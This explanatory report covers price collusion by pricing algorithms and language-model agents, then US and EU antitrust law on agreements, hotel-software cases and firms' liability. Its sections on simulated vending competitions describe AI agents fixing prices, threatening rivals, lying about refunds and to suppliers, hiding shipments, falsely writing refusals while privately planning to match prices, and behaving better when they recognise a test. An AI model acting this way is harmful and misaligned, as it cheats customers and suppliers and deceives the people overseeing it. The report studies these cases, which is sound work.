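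Keppo and colleagues suggest that policymakers could encourage firms to use different algorithms, whereas Lee finds that some mixtures of models raise prices. They disagree partly because Keppo and colleagues start with two sellers that already collude and replace one of them, which leaves prices little room to rise. In Lee's results, switching two sellers in a DeepSeek-only market to Gemini raises the average price from 1.51 to 1.82, while switching two sellers in a Gemini-only market to DeepSeek lowers it from 2.29 to 1.82. Both changes make the market equally varied, so whether buyers gain depends on which model the sellers used before.

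The studies also found conflicting results on whether having more sellers prevents collusion. Five sellers failed to settle in experiments by Keppo and colleagues, but Lee's four Claude sellers captured 79% of the available profit, and in a single run by Bichler and colleagues, four agents that read raw records held the price at its maximum. Adding competitors does not guarantee lower prices when all of them are disposed to keep prices up.

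A market with one of each model came close to competition in Lee's experiment, but firms choose their software for profit and may not keep that arrangement. In his figures, two sellers that switch to Gemini in a DeepSeek-only market raise their profit gain from 0.24 to 0.59, and two that switch to DeepSeek in a Gemini-only market raise theirs from 0.72 to 0.87. Sellers in either market would therefore have a reason to move towards the mixture of the two models, where buyers pay 1.82 instead of the competitive price of 1.33.

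## What do language-model agents do when they run whole businesses and can talk to rivals?

In simulated business competitions during 2026, several leading models agreed with rivals to fix prices, and some then broke the agreements. Other models refused to collude. Unlike agents in the earlier pricing experiments, which could only post a price, the agents in these competitions also chose suppliers, answered customers and wrote to competitors, so they had more ways to profit at other people's expense.

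### Rival machines at one site

In Vending-Bench Arena, Andon Labs has several agents run vending machines at the same location for a simulated year, whereas Project Vend had a single shopkeeper with no competitors. The business works as in Vending-Bench 2. Agents may trade and cooperate, but each is scored only on its own money. According to TechFeed, agents in the July 2026 round could email one another and send money. They knew that their rivals were AI agents, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine.

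The instructions put heavy pressure on the agents to make money. Agents in Vending-Bench 2 are told that only their bank balance at the end of the year counts. According to the online page *Andon Labs*, which summarises part of the safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, the Arena prompt for that model included a threat to shut down underperforming agents.

### Cartels and broken truces

Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview all created price cartels, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). They also lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. An agent can use supplies this way without any agreement on prices. If it buys drinks at $1.50 and resells them to a rival at $1.90, the rival loses money on any sale below $1.90.

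Opus 4.8, tested in May, dropped the deception but still fixed prices, though less often. In one run it considered whether a rival might report it for collusion. It concluded that the rules did not forbid "tacit price coordination", emailed its agreement and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. The deal was not tacit, because the agent had accepted it in writing. With an increase of that size, a seller that paid $1.50 for a drink and raised its price from $2.00 to $2.68 would more than double its margin.

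Opus 4.8 also enforced such deals. It told one competitor that the competitor would "bleed out first" in a full price war, and asked it to restore its earlier prices. A Q-learning program can make this kind of threat only by cutting its price, but Opus 4.8 could make it by email before anyone lost a sale.

Claude Fable 5 went further in June, when it was the only model to propose fixing prices in five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 (Andon Labs, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, 2026). Opus 4.8 accepted some of its invitations, while GPT-5.5 accepted none, although it had joined price cartels in an earlier round. Fable 5 finished behind both competitors despite colluding.

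Five runs are few, so Andon Labs ran 24 more in a separate internal business simulation. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of its 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to form cartels, a gap at least this large would still turn up about one time in ten, so this is at best weak evidence of a real difference. Fable 5 also sent at least 12 times as many emails about coordination as Opus 4.8. It sent about six times as many emails overall, and the share about coordination was more than twice as high.

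In July, Claude Opus 5 competed with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of one deal. All three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

A one-cent cut was tempting because Arena customers almost always buy the cheapest option. At $2.15, three sellers who split the customers evenly would each earn about 22 cents per customer who came to the site. A seller that took all the customers at $2.14 would earn 64 cents, but only until the others cut their prices too.

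TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all its runs, while Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Andon Labs found that Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Sol still won the round with about $7,400, compared with about $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. Sol paid customers $655 in refunds, while Opus 5 paid $8.54 over six games.

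When a truce breaks, buyers benefit for as long as the price war lasts. Broken truces do not make Opus 5 safer to use, because a firm whose software keeps making and breaking cartels takes on the legal risk of a cartel without earning a steady profit from it.

### No cartels, but false quotes

In September, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 played four Arena games and never colluded. Andon Labs counted about thirty times when Opus 5.5 considered collusion and rejected it. There is less evidence about how GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 would respond to a rival like Fable 5 that persistently tries to recruit others into collusion, since neither faced one in these games.

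Together, the three agents finished with an average of about $26,600, 50% more than the July competitors. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games and averaged $10,530. Newer models are better at running the business, so the comparison cannot show how much the cartels added to profits, but the agents clearly did not need a cartel to make good money.

All three lied to suppliers instead. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier refused a discount. It then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched the false figure. Grok 4.7 told one wholesaler that another was charging $2.45 for soft drinks when the real price was $2.55. It also wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments.

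Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or its reasoning showed that it had invented the number. By that standard, GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model the company had seen lie to suppliers. All three agents would have passed a test for price fixing alone.

### With and without a private channel

The Arena involves many kinds of decisions, but a simpler experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) isolates pricing. Three to eight agents, each told to maximise its own profit, played a Bertrand game, in which sellers set prices and buyers favour the cheapest. Every agent paid a wholesale cost of 10.

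When the agents had a private channel, one agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which niche. By the third round, the agents had agreed on explicit price floors. Anthropic then removed every direct means of communication, but the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public board of listings.

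Anthropic also counts the matching prices as collusion, but they are weaker evidence than a written price floor. Sellers with identical costs would also charge the same price, about 10, under full competition. Only a shared price well above 10 would show that buyers were worse off, and the description of the game does not give the price. The earlier experiments with GPT-4 and Gemini are better evidence that agents can keep prices high without communicating, because their results include prices and a competitive benchmark.

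The study also suggests that matching comes easily because copies of one model in similar situations tend to make the same choice at the same time. When 30 agents began building a computer game together, 18 of them independently gave their branch of the code the same name. Sellers that are copies of one model may likewise arrive at the same high price without exchanging messages.

The same tendency can also destroy cooperation. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. The agents, which could talk to one another, settled on the same strategy. They then all betrayed one another at once, which sharply reduced their rewards. In a market, this would be like every seller starting a price war in the same round. Agents working for real firms will have different histories and often different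 models, so Anthropic expects them to vary more than these copies did.

Owners often want their agents to cooperate. In another of the experiments, three copies of a model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew about the others at the start. They began sabotaging one another's work. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of these conflicts ended in a truce, often after the agents had worked out that their orders clashed. Developers would like more of this behaviour in a shared codebase, but competing shops that agree to a truce on prices are forming a cartel. Training agents to settle their conflicts peacefully could therefore make them worse competitors unless they also learn when they shouldn't make a truce.

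### An auction with a chat window

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes auctions in which 13 models from 2025 could chat. Each game had three buyers, three sellers and eight rounds. Buyers submitted sealed bids and sellers submitted asking prices. Each matched pair traded at the midpoint between its bid and ask, so a seller that raised its ask by 10 and still found a match sold for 5 more. Sellers could gain by raising their asks together, because buyers would then have no cheaper seller to match with.

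The prompt told agents to maximise their total profit and explained how to send messages, but did not suggest what to write. It also told them that they were purely an execution algorithm and that another system handled risk checks, which may have discouraged them from thinking about the law.

Many sellers used the chat to set minimum prices, and some took turns winning rounds. For example, a GPT-4o seller proposed asking 70 while its partner asked 71, so that it would win that round and its partner would win the next. OpenAI's o3 model then read the records and gave each agent's conduct an "illegality score" out of 10. The table gives the share of games that scored 7 or more for the three companies with both kinds of model.

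| Company | Models that reason before answering | Models that answer directly |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4: 75%; Grok 3 Mini: 30% | Grok 3: 19% |
| DeepSeek | R1: 71% | V3: 26% |
| OpenAI | o4-mini: 62%; o3: 51% | GPT-4o: 23% |

The reasoning models scored higher in every case, perhaps because they were better at seeing how a joint price floor would raise profits. They also differ from the other models in age and training, so reasoning may not be the cause. Among the other models, the share ranged from 32% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 57% for Qwen-3.

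These percentages probably overstate price fixing. When the experimenters stopped sellers from writing to each other, some agents made deals with buyers instead. A Claude Opus 4 seller arranged to ask 40 while a buyer bid 64, so that they traded at 52, and repeated the arrangement six times. The judge scored this 9 out of 10. But a buyer and a seller who agree on a price are bargaining, as in many ordinary sales, and this buyer paid less than it bid. The scores also measure what agents wrote, not how much more buyers paid. One Claude Sonnet 4 seller wrote that the sellers had pushed prices from 66 to 83, but buyers' valuations could also have moved the price.

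### What a simulated cartel proves

Many of these agents knew or suspected that they were in a simulation, which could have made them behave worse or better than they would in a real business. Fable 5 thought it could reasonably skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". If it fixed prices for the same reason, it might behave better in a real shop.

Other evidence suggests that models behave better when they think someone is testing them. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured how often models cheated on a task designed to tempt them. Adding one line to the prompt that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%. The same line reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, used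 one task for this comparison, and did not involve prices.

The same doubt applies to the refusals in September. Opus 5.5 may have turned down thirty chances to collude because it objects to collusion, or because it recognised the test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice in 36% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Opus 5.5, and in 43% for the newer Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that the published results for Mythos 5.2 don't show whether this awareness improves or worsens its behaviour, or by how much.

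Agents are also recognizing the tests in more detail. In November, Fable 5.2 recalled the published paper on Vending-Bench while taking the solo test. 新智元 quotes it as remembering that every product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. An agent that knows the form of the demand formula is not in the position of a real shopkeeper, even if it uses that knowledge poorly.

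The order to maximise money does not fully explain the collusion, since GPT-5.5 refused every invitation in June and Opus 5.5 rejected collusion in September under the same kind of order. Many firms will also give their agents a profit target. Knowing the law does not guarantee that a model will obey it. In one run, Fable 5 ruled out price fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later pursued a pact with a competitor that it thought could pass as "market stabilization", with "plausible deniability". Opus 5 recognised that price fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, and later suggested splitting products or setting price floors anyway.

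The lack of enforcement is harder to dismiss. Agents in the July round could report misconduct to the management, but every report got only the same automatic reply. Opus 5 worked out that ignoring refund requests saved money and carried no clear penalty. Opus 4.8 once declined to collude because it was "risky and probably against the rules". This suggests that a believable penalty would deter some agents, though it might also teach them to hide misconduct. Fable 5 fixed prices but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids conduct that is easy to detect rather than conduct that does the most harm.

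So far, much of the price fixing has been easy to detect. The sellers in the Arena and the auctions wrote down who proposed a price, who accepted it and what would happen to anyone who undercut it. An investigator with access to the messages could reconstruct the deal, and a written agreement is much easier to prosecute than a pattern of similar prices. Agents that silently match a public listing leave no such messages. Fable 5 has shown how an agent might move from written agreements to silent matching. According to NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing*, it answered one cartel invitation by writing, "I can't and won't enter into any agreement to fix prices", while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. Anyone who read only its emails would think it had decided to compete.

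## When is a high price set by software unlawful, and who is liable?

Cartel law in the United States and the European Union forbids competitors from coordinating prices but does not forbid high prices themselves, so a court has to find out how a price came about. If the sellers in the two-seller market agree by email to charge 1.925, they are running an illegal cartel, but if each arrives at that price by watching the other, they have usually broken no law, even though buyers pay just as much. Pricing agents make it easier to reach such a price without an agreement. When agents do make an agreement, a court must also decide whether their owners are responsible.

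### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law of 1890, outlaws every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Every contract restrains someone, so the Supreme Court applies the section only to unreasonable restraints. Judges assess most restraints by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits, a test called the rule of reason. Price fixing between competitors is instead illegal per se, meaning that the agreement is an offence even if nobody can show that it raised a price. Individuals can go to prison for up to ten years, and buyers can sue for three times what they lost.

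Whoever brings the case must prove the agreement. Judges describe it as a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme", older phrases that the Third Circuit repeated in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026). The commitment can be unspoken, in which case lawyers call it a tacit agreement. This is easily confused with what economists call tacit collusion, which requires no commitment, only an expectation that rivals will respond to a price cut.

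Matching a competitor's price therefore doesn't violate Section 1 by itself. Judge Bea (2025) explains in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* that this is true even of "consciously parallel" conduct, in which a firm watches its competitors and does as they do. A shop can hardly avoid knowing what the shop across the street charges. The legal scholar Donald Turner argued in 1962 that a court could not sensibly order firms to ignore such knowledge, because it would be ordering them to act irrationally. A court also could not easily order them to charge the competitive price. In the two-seller market, a judge would need to know the cost and the whole demand formula to calculate that price, which is 1.473.

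Cartels seldom leave a written agreement, so American courts accept circumstantial evidence if parallel prices come with "plus factors" that make an agreement more likely. The Third Circuit names three kinds: a motive to fix prices, conduct that would make no sense in a competitive market, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as exchanged assurances. The court accepts that the first two prove little where there are few sellers, because each may keep its price up for fear of how the others would respond. Two Q-learning programs that had learned to punish price cuts would provide the first two factors, but no exchange of assurances.

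Article 101 of the EU treaty reaches somewhat further, because it forbids "concerted practices" as well as agreements. In a 1972 case about dye makers, the EU's Court of Justice defined a concerted practice as coordination that knowingly replaces the risks of competition with practical cooperation. The firms do not need a settled plan, but they must have some direct or indirect contact. Listening can be enough, because if a competitor tells a firm its prices for next month and the firm stays in the market without objecting, the Court presumes that the firm used the information.

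A firm in Europe may still adapt to what it sees competitors do. In 1993 the Court threw out the main findings against wood pulp producers that had announced similar prices at similar times. It held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation.

### People, platforms and programs

The easiest cases are those in which people agree on prices and software carries out the agreement. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon's American marketplace, pleaded guilty to fixing their prices and agreed to pay a $20,000 fine. He had written code that made his firm's pricing software follow the prices he had agreed with competitors. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Fights Loom as Companies Seek to Protect Platforms* describes a case about online wall décor as the Justice Department's first over algorithmic pricing.

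The British poster sellers Trod and GB Eye had a similar deal on Amazon's British site. GB Eye reported the cartel and escaped a fine, Trod paid £163,371, and one of Trod's directors was banned from running a company for five years. The software made no legal difference in either country, because the sellers' agreement to fix prices would have been illegal without it.

A shared system can also coordinate firms that never speak to each other. Eturas ran an online booking system for Lithuanian travel agencies. In August 2009 its administrator told the agencies through the system that it would cap online booking discounts at 3%. The software then enforced the cap, so an agency that tried to take 5% off a 1,000-litas holiday would charge 970 litas instead of 950. Agencies could give larger discounts only by taking extra technical steps.

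The Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency had read it. But an agency that knew of the cap could be presumed to have taken part unless it objected, reported the matter or showed, for instance, that it had regularly given bigger discounts. This presumption did not require proof that any agency had contacted another.

At the far end, independent agents learn to coordinate by watching prices. Harrington concluded in his 2019 article that this does not violate Section 1, because the programs exchange no assurances and their owners have no understanding with one another. The EU's wider concept probably doesn't cover it either, since competitors are allowed to adapt to publicly posted prices.

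The law is harder to apply to language-model agents that can write to competitors. When three vending agents settled on a minimum price of $2.15 a bottle in July 2026, they exchanged a proposal and acceptances, but no person took part. Fable 5's response to a cartel invitation would be easier for an owner to defend, because it refused to agree, though it privately planned to match its competitors' prices. American law allows companies to match prices without an agreement, and in Europe a clear objection is one way to rebut the presumption that a company took part in collusion. Buyers might pay the same price in both cases.

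### One program, two hotel cases

The two most important American rulings concern the same software, GuestRev. Cendyn sells the program to hotels, and it came from a company named Rainmaker. A hotel continuously sends GuestRev its prices and occupancy, including data that competitors cannot see, and gets back recommended room rates. Guests sued casino-hotels on the Las Vegas Strip and, separately, in Atlantic City, claiming the hotels had used GuestRev to push up prices. Both trial courts dismissed the claims at the outset. On appeal from a dismissal at that stage, judges take the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true and ask whether those facts would plausibly amount to a violation, so neither appeals court decided what the hotels or the software had done.

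The Las Vegas plaintiffs began with two theories. The first was a hub-and-spoke agreement, a price-fixing deal among competitors formed through a common supplier. The supplier is the hub, the competitors are the spokes, and the understanding that joins the competitors is the "rim". The trial judge found no sign of a rim, and the plaintiffs abandoned that theory on appeal. They kept the second, that the hotels' separate licences with Cendyn, taken together, restrained trade because prices had risen after the hotels signed them. The Department of Justice supported them in its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae in Support of Plaintiffs-Appellants* (2024).

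The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected the claim in August 2025. Judge Bea treated each licence as an ordinary sales contract and compared Cendyn to a tax adviser, who may raise a hotel's profits without helping to produce hotel rooms. He found that the licences did not weaken the hotels' incentive to compete, because each hotel could still gain guests by undercutting the others. The licences also did not limit the hotels' ability to compete, because a hotel could reject the recommended rate or use another vendor's program alongside Cendyn's. Similarly, if a research firm told every hotel that gamblers like to sleep late, the hotels might all start charging for late check-out while still competing with one another.

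Bea left two questions open. He wrote that his analysis "might change" if Cendyn had shared hotels' confidential information with their competitors, which these plaintiffs did not allege. He also did not decide whether a firm restrains trade when it hands binding pricing decisions to a third party. GuestRev has an "autopilot" setting that puts its prices straight into a hotel's system, but the plaintiffs had not based their case on it. The second question matters for pricing agents, which by definition set prices without anyone approving each change.

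In July 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, revived the Atlantic City case. These plaintiffs did pursue the hub-and-spoke theory. They alleged that the program processed each hotel's nonpublic data along with its competitors', and that every hotel knew this and knew the others knew it too. Hotels accepted the recommended rate about 90% of the time. They needed special permission to override it, which Cendyn said they should use only in cases of "need and extreme circumstances". Cendyn also scored hotels on how often they overrode the rate.

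The trial judge saw no agreement among the hotels in the complaint. In the opinion quoted by Holland & Knight (2026), the judge wrote that the complaint "never unambiguously alleges" that the program based its advice on data from all its users. The Third Circuit found the allegation clear enough and thought it unfair to demand technical detail about proprietary software before the plaintiffs had seen any evidence. The trial judge had also stressed that the hotels adopted the program over 14 years. The appeals court answered that the suspicious conduct was their continued use of the program from 2018 on, not when each hotel signed up.

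The plaintiffs also needed parallel conduct and plus factors. In 2022 the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. Casino-hotels normally have an extra reason to fill rooms, because guests gamble. The Third Circuit inferred that the hotels could afford to leave rooms empty only if each knew the others would not undercut it, and said it could "think of no other explanation".

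As Atlantic City's casino hotels earned more from rooms, they had less reason to sell them cheaply to attract gamblers. By the court's figures, rooms rose from 11% of the casinos' revenue in 2017 to 19% in 2019, while gambling fell from 72% to 55%. Renting 5% fewer rooms at 25% higher rates raises room revenue by about 19%. Whether a single hotel would have gained by cutting its rates depends on how many guests it would have won and how much they would have gambled, and the plaintiffs will eventually need evidence on both.

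The opinion ends with a test borrowed from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). If it would be illegal for "a guy named Bob" to collect every competitor's confidential pricing information and then tell them all what to charge, it is probably illegal for an algorithm too. The test works well for a shared vendor, but it suggests that pricing by independent learning agents is probably lawful. Two employees of different hotels who only watch each other's public prices are doing nothing illegal, and the test gives no reason to treat two programs more strictly.

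### Do the rulings conflict?

Lawyers disagree about whether the two decisions conflict. Alston & Bird (2026) see a split between the courts in nearly identical cases, and *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels* (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the ruling may lead to Supreme Court review. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) argues that the decisions are largely reconcilable, because the plaintiffs pursued different theories and alleged different facts about confidential data.

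Arnold & Porter's account of what the courts decided is more accurate. The Ninth Circuit assumed that the hotels had no agreement with one another, since the plaintiffs had given up that claim, while the Third Circuit decided only whether such an agreement was plausible. The Third Circuit disagreed with the trial judge in Nevada rather than the Ninth Circuit. The New Jersey judge had followed the Nevada judge's reasoning, which the Ninth Circuit never reviewed.

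Arnold & Porter also count the hotels' adherence to the recommendations as a difference between the cases, but this is less convincing because the Las Vegas plaintiffs alleged the same 90% figure and a similar need for permission to override. Bea remarked that a hotel might follow the advice because it trusts it or finds it convenient, while the Third Circuit wrote that the figure "certainly supports an inference of an agreement". The figure alone is consistent with either reading, since hotels would also often accept advice that was good for each of them separately, just as landlords reportedly accept 80–90% of the rents their software recommends.

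Cendyn sold the same products in both cities, so unless it set them up differently, they pool competitors' data in both or in neither. If evidence in the Atlantic City case shows that they do not pool it, the main reason for treating the two cases differently disappears.

The Las Vegas case was already over when the Third Circuit ruled. In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear it with more judges, according to Law360's *Gibson, et al. v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al*, and the Supreme Court declined to take it on April 20, 2026. The Atlantic City case went back to the trial court, where the plaintiffs face a higher burden of proof. Other trial courts have reached different results. Arnold & Porter lists rulings that let claims proceed over rental software from RealPage and Yardi, and the March 2026 dismissal of a case involving the travel technology company Amadeus.

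Both appeals courts treat pooled nonpublic data as important, but pooling is only loosely related to whether buyers are harmed. The two copies of GPT-4 that charged near-monopoly prices had no vendor pooling their confidential data. Conversely, a vendor might pool confidential data to forecast demand and still recommend the rate that is best for each hotel alone. Section 1 forbids an understanding between competitors, and pooled data is evidence of one.

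### Routes that need no agreement

A firm can also break American antitrust law by acting alone. Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids monopolising a market or trying to, and Section 5 of the FTC Act, which only the FTC can enforce, forbids "unfair methods of competition" more broadly. The FTC relied on both in its 2023 lawsuit against Amazon, and used Section 5 against a pricing program called Project Nessie. The FTC alleges that Nessie predicted which of Amazon's price increases other online shops would follow, made those increases, and kept the prices up once the shops had followed. It says Amazon gained more than $1 billion this way. Amazon replies that Nessie was meant to stop price matching from driving prices unsustainably low, and that the company dropped the program years ago because it did not work as intended.

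The two-seller market shows why such a program can be profitable. Suppose seller A raises its price from 1.473 to 1.70 for one round to test whether B follows. If B does not follow, A earns 0.185 instead of 0.223, a loss of 0.038. If B follows, A earns 0.304, a gain of 0.081 in every round the new price lasts. If a successful increase lasts ten rounds and A abandons an unsuccessful one after a single round, the experiment is profitable on average as long as B follows at least one time in twenty. A program that can predict who will follow earns more. Even when B follows, it has promised nothing, so there is no agreement to prosecute.

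A federal judge allowed the Nessie claim to proceed in September 2024, and the court set the trial for February 2027. The FTC must contend with a 1984 appeals court ruling on petrol additives, which held that pricing practices adopted without collusion are unfair under Section 5 only if they are oppressive in some way, such as having an anticompetitive purpose or lacking a legitimate business reason. A program built to find shops that will follow price rises might meet that standard. A learning algorithm told only to make money is a much harder case, because its owner's purpose and business reason both look ordinary.

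In Europe, Article 102 forbids the abuse of a dominant position, and several firms can hold such a position together. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), published on September 3, state that this "collective dominance" can arise from tacit coordination, with no agreement or corporate link between the firms. Four factors matter:

- The firms can arrive at a shared idea of how to coordinate, such as following the market leader.
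- Each can see whether the others are keeping to it.
- A credible response deters any of them from departing from it.
- Neither outside competitors nor customers can upset it.

Two sellers holding a price of 1.925 under threat of a return to 1.473 would closely fit the concept of collective dominance. The European Commission notes that the prospect of a return to normal competition may be enough of a deterrent, and that nobody has to prove an actual threat or punishment. It also expects software to widen the concept's reach. Algorithms from platforms or other outside suppliers may help dissimilar firms coordinate, and AI may let firms observe one another in previously opaque markets. In a footnote, it adds that growing use of algorithms may lead to more findings of collective dominance, although authorities have so far rarely used Article 102 against tacit coordination.

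Experiments suggest that the third factor, a deterrent to price cuts, would often be missing. GPT-4 sellers hardly responded to a rival's price cut, and sellers that keep prices high by mistake have no deterrent at all. However, German petrol stations whose local rivals had all adopted pricing software became quicker to follow price cuts, which could serve as a deterrent.

Collective dominance is lawful unless the firms abuse it. The guidelines cover only exclusionary abuses, meaning conduct that keeps competitors out or holds them back. Selling below cost to drive away a cheaper newcomer could qualify, even if only one of the two sellers did it. Charging 1.925 could be an abuse of dominance only if the price counted as excessive and therefore exploitative. For exploitative abuses, the European Commission says only that the same principles of dominance apply.

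Excessive prices are hard to prove. In the two-seller market, the monopoly price is 93% above cost, but the competitive price is already 47% above cost, so the monopoly price is only 31% higher than the competitive price. Recent European cases have mostly concerned medicines whose prices rose several-fold. When the Commission consulted on a draft, ITIF's *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Article 102* (2024) objected that collective dominance based on agreements adds nothing to Article 101. This objection is fair for agreements but does not apply to tacit coordination, which Article 101 does not cover.

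### Banning the algorithm instead of the agreement

Harrington proposes making certain pricing algorithms illegal in themselves, whether or not their owners had any contact. Courts cannot see into managers' heads, so they look for the messages by which managers came to share a plan to punish price cuts. Harrington argues that such messages are not needed when a program sets the price, because an investigator can find the plan by reading the code or by repeatedly testing how the program responds to made-up price histories.

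He suggests experiments to decide which ones. Researchers would let learning programs compete in simulated markets until some settled on high prices and others on competitive ones. They would then look for properties common among the programs that charged high prices and rare among the others, such as a sharp price cut after a rival's cut. They would run the simulations again with those properties forbidden, to check that collusion declined and that the ban did not remove too much of what makes pricing software useful, such as quick adjustment to changes in demand.

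Punishment is hard to identify in practice because competing sellers also respond to price cuts. In the two-seller market, suppose a rival cuts its price from 1.925 to 1.66. A seller interested only in its next round's profit would cut its own to about 1.55 and earn 0.304. A seller that punishes the rival by charging 1.473 would earn 0.297. The punishment costs it just over 2% of one round's profit, so an investigator would need a very good estimate of demand to tell the two apart from a single response. Later prices are more revealing, because a punisher may stay at 1.473 even when 1.55 would earn more, or return to 1.925 when it has no immediate reason to.

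A ban on harsh responses would also miss many high prices. A seller whose rule is to match every cut would charge 1.66, which is milder than the competitive reply of 1.55, yet matching leaves rivals no reason to undercut. The ban also wouldn't cover high prices that need no punishment, such as most of those in Frick's simulations or those of the randomly pricing seller that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe.

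The prices a language model charges also depend heavily on its instructions and on how its owner connects it to the market, a problem that Harrington's 2019 article could not have dealt with. An investigator would have to test the whole arrangement, including the instructions, the market record and the agent's notes, and repeat the test whenever the owner changed any of them.

A ban of this kind would still help firms, because they could test their software before using it. Under current law, a firm cannot easily tell whether a court will later infer an agreement from a competitor's choice of vendor. Lawmakers have so far preferred narrower rules. LexBlog's *2025 antitrust round up* (2026) counts three states with their own laws on pricing algorithms.

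### Who answers for the software?

If a firm's software agent fixes a price with a competitor's agent, the firm can hardly escape liability by arguing that no employee knew. American law holds companies responsible for what employees do in the course of their work and at least partly for the company's benefit, even if they disobey orders. In 1972 an appeals court upheld Hilton Hotels' Sherman Act conviction because a purchasing agent in Portland had threatened to stop buying from a supplier that would not contribute to a local hotel association. His managers had told him not to take part in such a boycott. Under EU law, liability likewise depends on whether the person had authority to act for the firm, not on whether its directors knew.

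Software cannot be an employee, because it is not a legal person. Its owner therefore has less room to deny responsibility than an employer would, since the acts of a tool are the acts of whoever uses it. In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the European Commission compares a pricing algorithm to an employee or outside consultant working under the firm's direction or control. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view outside competition law in 2024. It ordered Air Canada to pay a customer whom the airline's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, although the airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

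A firm's control over pricing software is less obvious when a vendor runs the software and decides how it works. The Court of Justice dealt with a comparable problem in 2016, in a Latvian case in which an outside contractor had used one bidder's prices to prepare two competitors' bids. It held that a firm is liable for an independent contractor's conduct if the firm directed or controlled the contractor, knew of the scheme and meant to contribute to it, or could reasonably have foreseen the scheme and accepted the risk. Foreseeability may matter most for AI agents. A shop that reads that similar agents formed cartels in tests, then installs one, gives it an email account and tells it only to maximise profit would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a cartel.

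A lack of human intent is therefore no great obstacle to attributing an agent's conduct to a firm. Hilton was liable for a boycott that its managers did not intend. Under Article 102, the European Commission points out, abuse is an "objective" concept that requires no proof of intent, and a dominant firm is responsible even for its distributors when they carry out a policy that it decided. Section 1 and Article 101 are harder to apply because they require an agreement, and a firm can be held to an agreement through its agent only if the agent made one. An agent that emails its acceptance of a price floor has done so. But if two Q-learning programs have merely adjusted their estimates until neither undercuts the other, neither program's table of estimates contains anything that a judge would recognise as a commitment to the other side.

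Contract law already recognizes agreements made by software. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed its terms. It would be odd if the same exchange of messages could bind two shops to a purchase but could not count as an agreement between them on what price to charge.

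When a case depends on what someone knew, judges have looked to the people behind the program. In 2020 Singapore's highest court considered trades in which a program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on the trading platform. To decide whether the seller had known of the mistake, the court examined what the programmer knew and had in mind. This approach works for a program that does only what its code specifies, but it works badly for a language model, because the model's developer may know nothing about the market and its owner may never have thought about rivals.

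Intention also affects the penalty. The US Supreme Court held in 1978 that criminal antitrust liability requires intent, so an owner who neither knew of nor wanted an agent's deal has a much better defence against prosecution than against a lawsuit for damages. EU fines require intention or negligence, and careless supervision of an agent could count as negligence.

Vendors can be liable too, even if they sell nothing in the market where prices rose. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, organised meetings and kept records for cartels in plastics additives, and the Court of Justice upheld the fines against it in 2015. It had meant to contribute to the cartels' aims and knew what their members were doing. The Lithuanian authority fined Eturas along with the travel agencies. In the United States, a vendor and a single hotel cannot fix prices between themselves, as Bea notes, because they do not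 compete. But the Third Circuit wrote that Cendyn's program is unlawful if it facilitates an agreement among several hotels, whether it is called a hub, an intermediary or a conduit.

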